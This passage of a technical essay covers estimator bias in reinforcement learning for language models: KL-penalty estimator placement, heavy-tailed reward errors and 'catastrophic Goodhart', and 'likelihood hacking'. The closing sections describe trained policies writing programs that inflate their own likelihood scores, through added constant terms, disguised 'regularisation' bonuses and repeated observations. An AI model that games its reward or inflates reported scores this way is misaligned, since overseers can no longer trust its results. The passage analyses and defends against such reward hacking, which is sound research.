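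*On Multilevel Monte Carlo Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Deep Latent Variable Models* (Shi and Cornish, 2021) proves that the gradient estimate has finite variance under conditions that Shi and Cornish call reasonable, and reports better results than the importance-weighted bound for the same expected compute. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Variational Auto-Encoders Using Coupled Markov Chains* (Ruiz et al., 2021) gives conditions under which a different construction has finite computation time and variance. A policy that writes its own models can break such conditions, so designers can't assume they will still hold as training continues.

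### A model trained to enlarge the bias

Luo and colleagues also ran the clearest test of what happens when training pushes a lower bound down. They trained a neural network that draws 20 hidden numbers z and then a point x in the plane, so the probability p(x) is an evidence with z as the unknown. The target p* was shaped like a funnel: the first coordinate is normal with standard deviation 1.35, and the second is normal with a standard deviation equal to the exponential of the first. Training minimised

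KL(p‖p*) = E[log p(x) − log p*(x)],

which requires lowering log p(x) at the model's own samples.

When the importance-weighted bound replaced log p(x), the estimated divergence went to minus infinity unless the number of draws was very large. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the large negative estimates were due to bias. The optimiser had found parameters that made the bound extremely loose, and the model did not converge to the target. With SUMO, training was noisy but converged, even when the expected amount of computation was small.

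This directly shows parameters being trained to enlarge an estimator's bias. The test is small, with a two-dimensional target and one type of network. The optimiser could also follow the gradient of the bias, whereas a policy that receives only scores would have to find the same weakness by trial and error.

The runs failed partly because the network that proposes values of z was also trained to minimise the bound, which rewarded poor proposals. Luo and colleagues therefore tried a minimax version, in which the proposal maximises the bound while the model minimises it. With enough draws, this works because the proposal can adapt faster than the model can move away from it. The bias is still unbounded, however, and the minimax version needed much more compute than SUMO.

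They found a similar pattern with policies. The task was to set 100 or 500 binary variables to maximise a sum of random weights on single variables and pairs. One policy set each variable independently. Another set them one after another, which captures how they interact but made training with 500 variables 19.2 times slower than with SUMO. A third drew hidden numbers, then set all the variables at once, so its log-probability had to be estimated.

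Without an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, the third policy did reasonably well with the importance-weighted bound. The bonus improved all the policies, but it also rewards lowering the log-probability of the policy's own choices. With the bonus, training on the bound was unstable and ended up no better than the independent policy. SUMO worked with and without the bonus, although its variance slowed convergence. Each problem size had only one instance, so the bound's failure with the bonus matters more than the exact ranking.

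### What clipping and the jackknife give back

When training raises log-probability, removing the bias matters much less. Luo and colleagues fitted generative models to MNIST (handwritten digits) and OMNIGLOT (characters from many alphabets). The table gives the negative log-likelihood of test images in nats, averaged over three runs. Lower is better. The column headings give the number of terms, or the expected number for SUMO.

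| Training objective | MNIST, 5 | MNIST, 15 | MNIST, 50 | OMNIGLOT, 5 | OMNIGLOT, 15 | OMNIGLOT, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 85.97 | 85.99 | 85.88 | 106.79 | 106.98 | 106.84 |
| Importance-weighted bound | 85.28 | 84.89 | 84.50 | 104.96 | 104.53 | 103.99 |
| Jackknife | – | – | 84.75 | – | – | 104.08 |
| SUMO | 85.09 | 84.71 | 84.40 | 104.85 | 104.29 | 103.79 |

SUMO beat the importance-weighted bound by only 0.10 to 0.24 nats, and it needed gradient clipping to do so. Clipping shrinks any gradient above a chosen size, which brings some bias back. For example, if a gradient estimate is −1 in 99 runs out of 100 and +149 in the other, its average is +0.5. Clipping at 10 changes the average to −0.89, which has the wrong sign. Clipping removes the rare, heavily weighted corrections that SUMO depends on. Luo and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of clipping worked best,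 but they did not clip in the funnel and binary-variable experiments, where the bias would have done more harm.

The jackknife is a cheaper correction that removes only the largest part of the bias. Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, applied it to the importance-weighted bound. The first-order version is

K × L_K − (K − 1) × (average of L_(K−1) over the K ways to leave out one draw).

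If the bias is −c/K for some constant c, the first part contributes −c and the second contributes +c, so they cancel. Higher-order versions combine estimates at more sample sizes to cancel smaller bias terms. In *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023), the number of draws inside each logarithm determines the bias, and averaging over more subsets of a larger pool reduces the variance.

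The jackknife correction adds variance. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) points out that its result is also no longer a lower bound on the log evidence. Suppose a program's likelihood is 1 with prior probability 0.9 and 0.01 otherwise, so its log evidence is −0.104. With two draws, the ordinary bound averages −0.169 and the jackknife averages +0.122, which corresponds to a probability above one. A policy could learn to write programs whose log evidence the jackknife overestimates. In the table, the jackknife also did slightly worse than the ordinary bound.

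### An unbiased value can have a biased gradient

The KL penalty that holds a policy near its reference shows that unbiased estimates are not always enough. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so training code estimates it from the texts the policy writes. Write r = π_ref(y)/π(y) for the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the current policy's. Two common estimators are

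K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

K1 and K3 both average to KL(π‖π_ref), because r averages to one over the policy's own outputs. K3 is never negative, and it varies much less than K1 when the policy is close to the reference. If the reference produces two outputs equally often and the policy produces one of them 40 per cent of the time, K3's variance is about 1,300 times smaller than K1's. If the policy produces that output only 10 per cent of the time, K3's variance is no smaller than K1's.

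The policy's parameters affect both the value of an estimator k(y) and the chance of writing y, so the correct gradient has two parts:

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)].

If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats k(y) as a fixed number and computes only the second part of the gradient. If the code instead puts the estimate in the loss, the formula that automatic differentiation works on, it computes only the first part.

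For K1, ∇k(y) is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero. The reward placement therefore gives the correct gradient, while the loss placement adds noise but no penalty. For K3, ∇k(y) is (1 − r)∇log π(y). Its average is minus the average of ∇log π(y) over the reference policy's outputs. This equals the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Placing K3 in the loss therefore minimises this opposite divergence, which still pulls the policy towards the reference. Placing K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence.

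Suppose the reference produces outputs A and B equally often, while the policy produces B only 10 per cent of the time. A working penalty should make B more common. K1 does this because it is −1.61 for B and +0.59 for A. K3 is 2.39 for B and 0.14 for A, so using it as a penalty in the reward makes B even rarer and pushes the policy further from the reference. The table gives this example's gradient with respect to the log-odds of B, where a negative number means that training makes B more common.

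| Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Example | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | −0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | +0.202 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | −0.400 | Stable |

The last column comes from *A Comedy of Estimators* by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025). They trained the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of the MATH dataset, with penalty strengths β from 0.05 to 1. They applied the estimators to each token and summed the results, so K3 in the loss minimises the opposite divergence at each token, given the text the policy has written so far.

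K3 in the reward led to complete or partial collapse at every β. K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused this instability, since the average gradient is the same as with no penalty.

K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, trained stably but did worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, switching to K1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's scores improved by 16 and 4 per cent. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and in a shorter Qwen run, doing this with either K1 or K3 also beat using K3 in the loss alone. These results favour the correct gradient, but the size of the gains remains unexplained. Shah and colleagues measured the policies' entropy and their divergence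 from the reference policy, and neither accounted for the difference.

They also tested asynchronous training, in which older copies of the policy write the texts and all four placements have biased gradients. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised Qwen3-4B on Countdown and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, while runs with the other placements, or with no penalty, were unstable. But on a code-reasoning task with ordinary training, using no penalty worked best. An unbiased gradient ensures only that training applies the penalty the designers chose. That penalty may still be unnecessary, or too weak against heavy-tailed reward errors.

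### Between average reward and log-likelihood

Some current methods avoid the choice between a biased logarithm and a noisy correction by choosing an objective that a fixed number of samples can estimate without bias. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p and a program checks its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises p. Raising log p instead would give hard problems more weight, because its gradient is ∇p/p. The logarithm can be written as

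log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …,

where (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the first N terms when the policy makes N attempts per problem. The method, MaxRL, averages ∇log π over the successful attempts only, and makes no update if every attempt fails. This is exactly unbiased for the gradient of the shortened series.

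Unlike Russian roulette, MaxRL always stops at the same term and needs no large multipliers. It is still biased relative to log p, but in a known direction, because it always gives hard problems less weight. For a problem the policy solves 1% of the time, the weight on ∇p is 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning, 14.9 in MaxRL with 16 attempts, 72 with 128 attempts, and 100 for log p. More attempts therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise.

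A small network trained on a million mazes did better with MaxRL using 4 attempts per maze than with ordinary reinforcement learning using 128. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter language model improved more slowly with MaxRL at first but overtook the alternatives after about 30 passes through the data. Two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL, using 16 attempts per problem, matched or beat GRPO-trained models on four mathematics tests. When a perfect checker could pick out correct answers, the GRPO-trained models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL-trained ones.

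*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) varies the strength of this reweighting through a parameter γ, using objectives whose gradient approaches p^(−γ)∇p as the number of attempts grows. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives MaxRL, and values above 1 favour hard problems even more strongly than log p does. Each objective has an unbiased estimator for a fixed number of attempts, so changing γ affects only the objective and the variance.

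Zheng splits the variance into a part from the random number of successes and a part from differences between successful attempts. Suppose the average ∇log π over successful attempts has length one, and the total variance of ∇log π for one success is also one. For the problem solved one time in a hundred, with 16 attempts, the formula gives an update variance of 0.0012 at γ = 0, 0.27 at γ = 1 and 19 at γ = 2. The average update grows almost in proportion to the square root of the variance, so the problem's signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. But in a mixed batch with one step size, its noise can drown out the signal from easier problems.

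Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric and the noise, and need not be 1. This result is theoretical, with illustrative curves but no training runs, whereas MaxRL has been tested on several tasks. Both methods also assume that the checker is right. When the policy can't yet solve a problem, a single false pass among 16 attempts determines the whole update under MaxRL.

### When a known bias is the better choice

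*Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Cost* (2018) compares random stopping with stopping at a fixed point for costs that build up over time. It scores each method by its squared bias plus a chosen weight times its variance. If the weight is above zero, fixed stopping scores better when the compute budget is small enough, because random stopping must multiply the few late terms it samples by very large factors to stay unbiased.

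But bias is largest when the budget is small, and removing it can still help. In *Neural Empirical Bayes*, Vandegar, Kagan and colleagues (2021) learned the distribution of hidden causes behind noisy observations, using log-evidence estimates with and without a Russian roulette correction. They then trained a classifier to tell real observations from regenerated ones. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. With 10 draws inside the logarithm, the correction improved the score from 0.82 to 0.65 on one problem, 0.69 to 0.56 on another and 0.80 to 0.67 on a third. With 128 draws or more, it made no consistent difference.

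When a policy writes models and is rewarded with their log evidence, the lower bound with a few hundred draws is usually the better choice. Its bias is small when the draws cover the posterior well, and even when they don't, a lucky run can't overestimate the log evidence by hundreds of nats. This matters most if the code keeps the highest-scoring programs. An unbiased estimate of log evidence makes sense when each draw takes a lot of compute, the optimiser only averages rewards, and designers have checked that the variance stays finite on the programs the policy writes.

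If the same bound also trains the proposal, adding draws tightens the bound but can weaken the proposal's gradient relative to its noise (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018, *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*). With an unbiased estimator such as SUMO, the proposal's average gradient is zero, so Luo and colleagues trained the proposal to reduce variance instead. Designers can also train the proposal on a looser bound and compute the reward with more draws.

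If training lowers a log-probability, as it does with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, an upper bound or an unbiased estimator with finite variance is safer than a lower bound, even if noisier. If both take too much compute, the minimax version with many draws is a reasonable fallback. An estimated KL divergence that stays well below zero is a clear sign that this fallback has failed.

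## Check the tails of the error

The KL penalty that holds a policy near its reference policy does not directly limit how far the estimated reward can rise. A tiny change in probabilities can greatly shift the average score if some outputs have enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues proved that whether this can happen depends on the tail of the error. In their theorems, the score U is the true reward V plus an error X, and the tails are those of the distribution over the reference policy's outputs.

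### A large gain for a small divergence

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a hundred million outputs, and they average 20,000. A policy that raises their probability to 10⁻³, and scales down everything else to match, adds about 20 to its average score. Its divergence from the base policy is

10⁻³ log(10⁻³/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats.

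The same gain requires less divergence further into the tail. Raising the chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

By Theorem 1, any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be changed to raise its mean by any amount while keeping the divergence from the original as small as required. The proof raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t, which adds at least c to the mean as t grows. The divergence is at most about c/t times the log of one over the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

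Theorem 2 is the converse result that if the distribution is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of d nats can move the mean by at most √(2d), so 0.0105 nats can move it by at most 0.145.

Theorem 3 applies the construction to language models. A model adds one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore multiply the probability of every text scoring above t by one factor and that of every other text by another, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution.

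Together, the three theorems show that if errors make the score heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high average scores while their divergence from the base policy and their gain in true reward both approach zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result holds even if error and true reward are not independent. If the true reward in the example is normal with standard deviation 1, the policy that gained 20 in average score changed the average true reward by at most 0.145. That policy behaves like the base policy 999 times in 1,000, so someone reading a few dozen samples would probably notice nothing.

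### When a looser penalty helps

Theorem 4 covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty strength β falls to zero. That policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with variances 1 and 4, the true reward rises by 1/β and the error by 4/β, so a fifth of the increase in U comes from the true reward.

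Tails that fall exactly exponentially count as light, but the theorem's conclusion fails for them. Suppose the error's tail falls like e^(−x) and the true reward is normal with variance 1. As β falls towards 1, the average score goes to infinity but the true reward rises by only 1, and for β below 1 no best policy exists. The theorem requires tails that fall faster than any exponential.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only outputs scoring at least t, and describe what happens as t grows. Both assume that error and true reward are independent. If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense) that is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the kept outputs approaches the base policy's average. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the kept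 outputs grows without limit.

The tail matters because it determines how much a higher true reward helps an output pass the threshold. With a normal error and a threshold of 10, an output with true reward 3 is about 170 billion times as likely to pass as one with true reward 0. With the 1/t² tail and a threshold of 10,000, the output with true reward 3 is only 0.06 per cent more likely to pass.

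*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for best-of-N selection, which samples N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, when the true reward is bounded. For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the share of selected answers that are correct as N grows without limit.

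| Error added to the score | Correct winners |
|---|---|
| Normal, same variance for all answers | 100% |
| Tail falls like e^(−x) | 73% |
| Tail falls like 1/x² | 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct and 2 if wrong | 0% |

The last row resembles the earlier choice between outputs A and B. Even when the errors have light tails, selection can favor worse outputs if their reward estimates are noisier.

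A heavy-tailed error may also lower the true reward only when N is large. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, when errors came from Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then fell within 512 candidates. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is still heavy-tailed, but the true reward was still rising at 512 candidates.

### Errors that stay and errors that are redrawn

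These theorems concern two different kinds of error. Theorem 3 requires an error tied to the output itself. Its proof raises a text's probability according to that text's *average* reward, so the error must recur when the policy writes that text again. For example, a reward model might always give some strange phrase a score of 10,000, and a policy can learn to write that phrase.

By contrast, mean-zero errors that the estimator redraws at every evaluation average out of the policy gradient, as output B's did earlier. A policy can therefore exploit them only through selection (to which Theorem 5 applies) or a nonlinear step. Even with plain averaging, though, if the errors have infinite variance, so does the sampled gradient, and a single estimate in a finite batch can determine an update.

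Errors from importance weights are redrawn for each score if the code draws fresh values each time, and stay fixed if it reuses a seed or a stored set of draws. For the three tosses, the narrower proposal produces weights whose tail falls like 1/x², as the errors do in the worked example. But with fresh draws a policy cannot gain 20 for 0.01 nats, because the program's estimate averages 1/12 no matter how often the policy writes that program.

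Taking the logarithm of an estimate that averages to Z makes the upper tail of the error at worst exponential, however heavy the tail of the weights. This follows from the earlier result that the chance of overshooting by b nats is at most e^(−b), and it puts log evidence in the table's second row or better. When the tail of the weights falls like 1/x², the log error's tail falls like e^(−2b). If two equally common programs have this error and differ by one nat, the better one makes up about 88 per cent of the very highest scores, and adding more candidates will not raise that share.

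### Measuring the tails

The Hill estimator is the usual way to measure how heavy a tail is. It takes the k largest of a set of positive scores and averages log(xᵢ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) over them, where x₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the next largest score. For a tail like 1/x^a, the result is close to 1/a, with a standard error of about 1/(a√k). For the 1/t² tail with k = 100, the estimate is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. Analysts plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays roughly level.

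A positive estimate does not by itself indicate a heavy tail. Standard normal data, which are light-tailed, give about 0.21 over the top 5 per cent of scores and 0.13 over the top 1 per cent, and the estimate keeps falling as the cutoff moves further out. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, which is a problem for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models trained on human preferences, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of the plot and fluctuated elsewhere, but Kwa and colleagues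 judged this consistent with a light tail.

They also searched for extreme scores directly, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that a policy writing it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain about 0.026 in reward. This is a far worse trade-off between reward and divergence than the theorems describe.

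These tests favour light tails but leave considerable doubt. They measure the whole score, and the error's tail could in principle differ. A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about outputs that occur once in a hundred million, which produce the gain in the worked example. The search tried a minute fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores are bounded and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice.

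A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also reports that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an eight-billion-parameter reward model, which received raw token IDs without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The set-up was deliberately weak, and the heavier tail appeared in the scores of the trained policy's outputs, whereas the theorems concern the base policy's.

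The tail of the scores may be the wrong thing to measure. Gui and colleagues compared scores with actual correctness for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the programming test MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. In one of these, which used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

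They also tested which statistics predict where limiting the number of candidates would help. The spread of the top scores predicted this worse than chance, at 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top-scoring candidates reached 0.983, and the ordinary accuracy with which a model ranks pairs of answers reached 0.972. A designer who can measure the true reward of only some outputs should probably choose the highest-scoring ones.

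The tail can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran a Hill estimator on 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that the values differed widely between prompts. However, they use "heavy tail" for bounded rewards with many responses close to the maximum, so their figures are not evidence about catastrophic Goodhart. They also warn that the estimator is very noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

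### Dependence between error and true reward

Theorems 4 to 6 assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems to fail in practice. They suspect this failure is why true reward fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

Even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward, selecting for higher scores may not keep raising true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the score threshold rises, the selected outputs come almost entirely from the noisy middle group. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0. I get 1, because within that group the outputs with true reward closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit,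 true reward stops improving.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two dependent cases. When true reward and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, selecting scores above a high threshold m gives an average true reward of about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The expected true reward at a score of m always rises with m if the true reward varies more than the error. If it varies less, a negative covariance between the two can make the expected true reward fall as m rises. For example, if the true reward has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, the expected true reward falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit of score, even though every tail is light.

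Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the true reward is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished merely useless over-optimisation from harmful over-optimisation. This case is harmful because true reward falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the true reward averages 1 before selection, keeping only scores above 100 leaves an average of about 0.0001 with a 1/x² tail and 0.000001 with a 1/x³ tail.

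Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume independence, so one commenter on the forum post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* went too far in concluding that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence". But a light tail alone cannot show that a reward is safe to optimise.

### Whether training reaches the bad policies

The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. In the worked example, a run that samples 800,000 outputs from the base policy has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing at least one error above 10,000. But it would contain about 80 errors above 100, and a policy that learns what those outputs have in common might then reach larger errors.

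Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, both the score and the divergence would more likely grow without limit, so true reward could still rise. They are more worried about training code that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe the exploited errors are. Under a fixed divergence, it can raise its score most by making rare exploits more severe, and it can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its normal answers fall back to the base policy's level. This argument comes from a toy model, and they did not test it in training.

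### Clipping and robust averages

The simplest remedy is to cap each score. With a cap of 100 in the worked example, a policy that makes capped scores more common, at a divergence of 0.0105 nats, raises the average by only about 0.4, compared with 20 without the cap. The cap must apply to each score separately. If a bounded function is applied to the *average* score instead, a policy can still reach a near-maximal value with almost no divergence and no gain in true reward.

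Clipping does harm when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses. By contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. Clipping importance weights biases their average downward. Capping the narrower proposal's weights at ten times the evidence lowers their average by a little over 1 per cent, but the evidence is not known in advance, and a cap set too low would make good programs hard to tell apart.

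A median of means discards less. It splits the draws into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Fully Heavy-tailed Dynamics* (2025) uses a guarantee for this method that holds even when the variance is infinite, provided some moment of order slightly above one is finite. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) treats the median of means as interchangeable with a truncated mean or Catoni's estimator, another robust average.

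Using the median of block averages makes evidence estimates much safer under selection. An ordinary average of 500 weights can exceed ten times the true evidence with probability up to 10 per cent. If we split the draws into 25 blocks of 20, the median exceeds that level only if at least 13 block averages do, which has a probability below one in a million.

But the median of a lopsided distribution is not its mean, so the estimate becomes biased. In the earlier program, which has half its posterior on one of 100,000 values, nearly every block misses that value, so the median of means almost always returns half the true evidence. A robust average also can't remove an error that is fixed for each output, because every run repeats it.

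Robust averages also cannot make learning from heavy-tailed rewards as fast as learning from light-tailed ones. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the worst-case reward lost over T rounds typically grows like T^(1/α) instead of √T, where α is the order of the highest moment with a known bound. For α = 1.5 and a million rounds, T^(1/α) is ten times √T.

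### Penalties other than KL

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as still the most popular regulariser in 2026. The main alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare output barely increases it. The policy that gained 20 in the worked example has a KL divergence of 0.0105 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

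*Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee that replaces independence with correlation. Let r be the correlation between score and true reward under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations. The score is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

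gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, a score gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so an increase in true reward is no longer guaranteed.

The bound needs finite variances, and the 1/t² tail barely fails that condition. For a heavier tail such as t^(−1.5), the chi-squared penalty fails as KL does, but more slowly. With that tail, a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 allows a gain of 3 from errors above 10⁴ and 30 from errors above 10⁸.

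The chi-squared penalty has only a small experimental advantage over KL for language models. *Correlated Proxies* uses a smaller reward model as the score for training and a larger one as the true reward. It reports a median true reward of 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs. In a simulated task of controlling blood glucose, the choice of divergence mattered less than whether the penalty compared the states that policies reach as well as their actions. Including states improved the result from about −74,000 to −48,000 with either divergence, but it requires training an extra network to estimate the divergence. The reported scores use the best penalty strength for each method.

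Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limit and log(1 + χ²) as the case of order 2. They prove that bounding a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also bounds the score gain when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition allows many heavy tails but not power laws. The bound on the gain does not shrink to zero as the divergence does.

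They tested the idea by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. But all runs used the same penalty coefficient β, and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL. Part of the benefit may come from the larger penalty, which a KL penalty with a larger β would also provide.

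When a policy is rewarded with estimated evidence, using more draws and rescoring winners should take priority over changing the penalty, because these penalties mainly keep a policy from seeking out fixed errors.

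## Check that the reported score is a likelihood at all

More draws, fixed temperatures and fresh seeds all bring an estimate closer to the quantity the code is estimating, but they don't help if that quantity is not the probability of the data. If a program adds 9 nats to its own score, the score will be 9 nats too high even with a perfect sampler.

Karwowski and colleagues named this failure likelihood hacking and gave it an exact definition. Let Z(y) be the evidence that a program assigns to a data set y. The program is likelihood hacking if

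M = Σ Z(y) ≠ 1,

where the sum runs over every data set the program could have received. For continuous data an integral replaces the sum. The definition also covers totals below one, although these usually lower the score.

### The test on eight outcomes

Three tosses have only eight possible outcomes, so code can estimate the evidence for each one and add up the estimates. The table gives the exact totals for four programs. The first follows the rules and puts a uniform prior on the chance of heads, and each of the others breaks one rule.

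| | Honest | Adds 9.21 nats | Observes the tosses twice | Computes p from the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 outcomes with all tosses alike | 0.250 | 2,500 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Each of the 6 mixed outcomes | 0.083 | 833 | 0.0095 | 1 |
| Total over all 8 | 1 | 10,001 | 0.343 | 8 |
| Log score for tail, head, tail | −2.48 | +6.73 | −4.65 | 0 |

The last column shows why the whole sum matters. A positive log score on binary data proves a fault, but a program that reads the tosses and then sets p to match them scores exactly zero on every data set, so its fault shows only in the total of 8.

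Karwowski and colleagues estimated each of the eight terms with sequential Monte Carlo and flagged a program if log M was more than 0.05 from zero. This tolerance allows for sampling error. If we averaged over 500 separate prior draws for each outcome, the honest program's total would have a typical error of 1.9 per cent, and the test would wrongly flag it in less than 1 per cent of checks.

The tolerance also leaves some room for cheating. A program could put the whole permitted excess on the observed sequence, raising that sequence's probability from 0.083 to 0.135 and its log score by 0.48 nats. For a simple program, reusing the same prior draws for all eight outcomes removes most of the need for a tolerance, because the eight correct likelihoods add up to one at any value of p, so the estimated total is also exactly one.

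The number of outcomes doubles with every toss, reaching about a billion after thirty. For larger data sets, we can sample data sets y from a reference distribution and average Z(y) divided by the probability of drawing y. This catches a program that inflates every score, but it would almost certainly miss one that adds a bonus only when it receives the training data.

### How programs inflated their scores

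The simplest hack in the experiment added a constant. PyMC's Potential construct adds any expression to a model's log probability, and statisticians use it for custom priors and constraints. One program used it to add −log(10⁻⁴) − log(1 − 10⁻⁴), or 9.21 nats, which multiplied the probability of every outcome by about 10,000. The program received a reward of +8.39. GRPO's baseline doesn't cancel this constant, because only programs that contain the Potential term receive it.

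Other programs gave the added term a respectable name. One drew the log-odds of heads from a normal distribution and then added a term labelled "regularisation":

−10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶).

This regulariser adds at least 6.9 nats to the score at every value of p, including 23 nats at p = 0.4 and 138 nats at p = 0.5, whereas a regulariser normally subtracts a penalty for extreme parameter values.

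More accurate inference would also raise this program's score. For tail, head, tail, the exact integral gives a log score of about +120, while a plain average over 500 prior draws would typically give only about +60, because few draws land close enough to 0.5. In the experiment, the +20 cap on rewards that Karwowski and colleagues added to keep training stable would have hidden this difference.

Observing the data twice is a more natural mistake, and with coin tosses it doesn't pay. Under a uniform prior the total is

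∫ (p² + (1 − p)²)³ dp = 12/35 ≈ 0.343,

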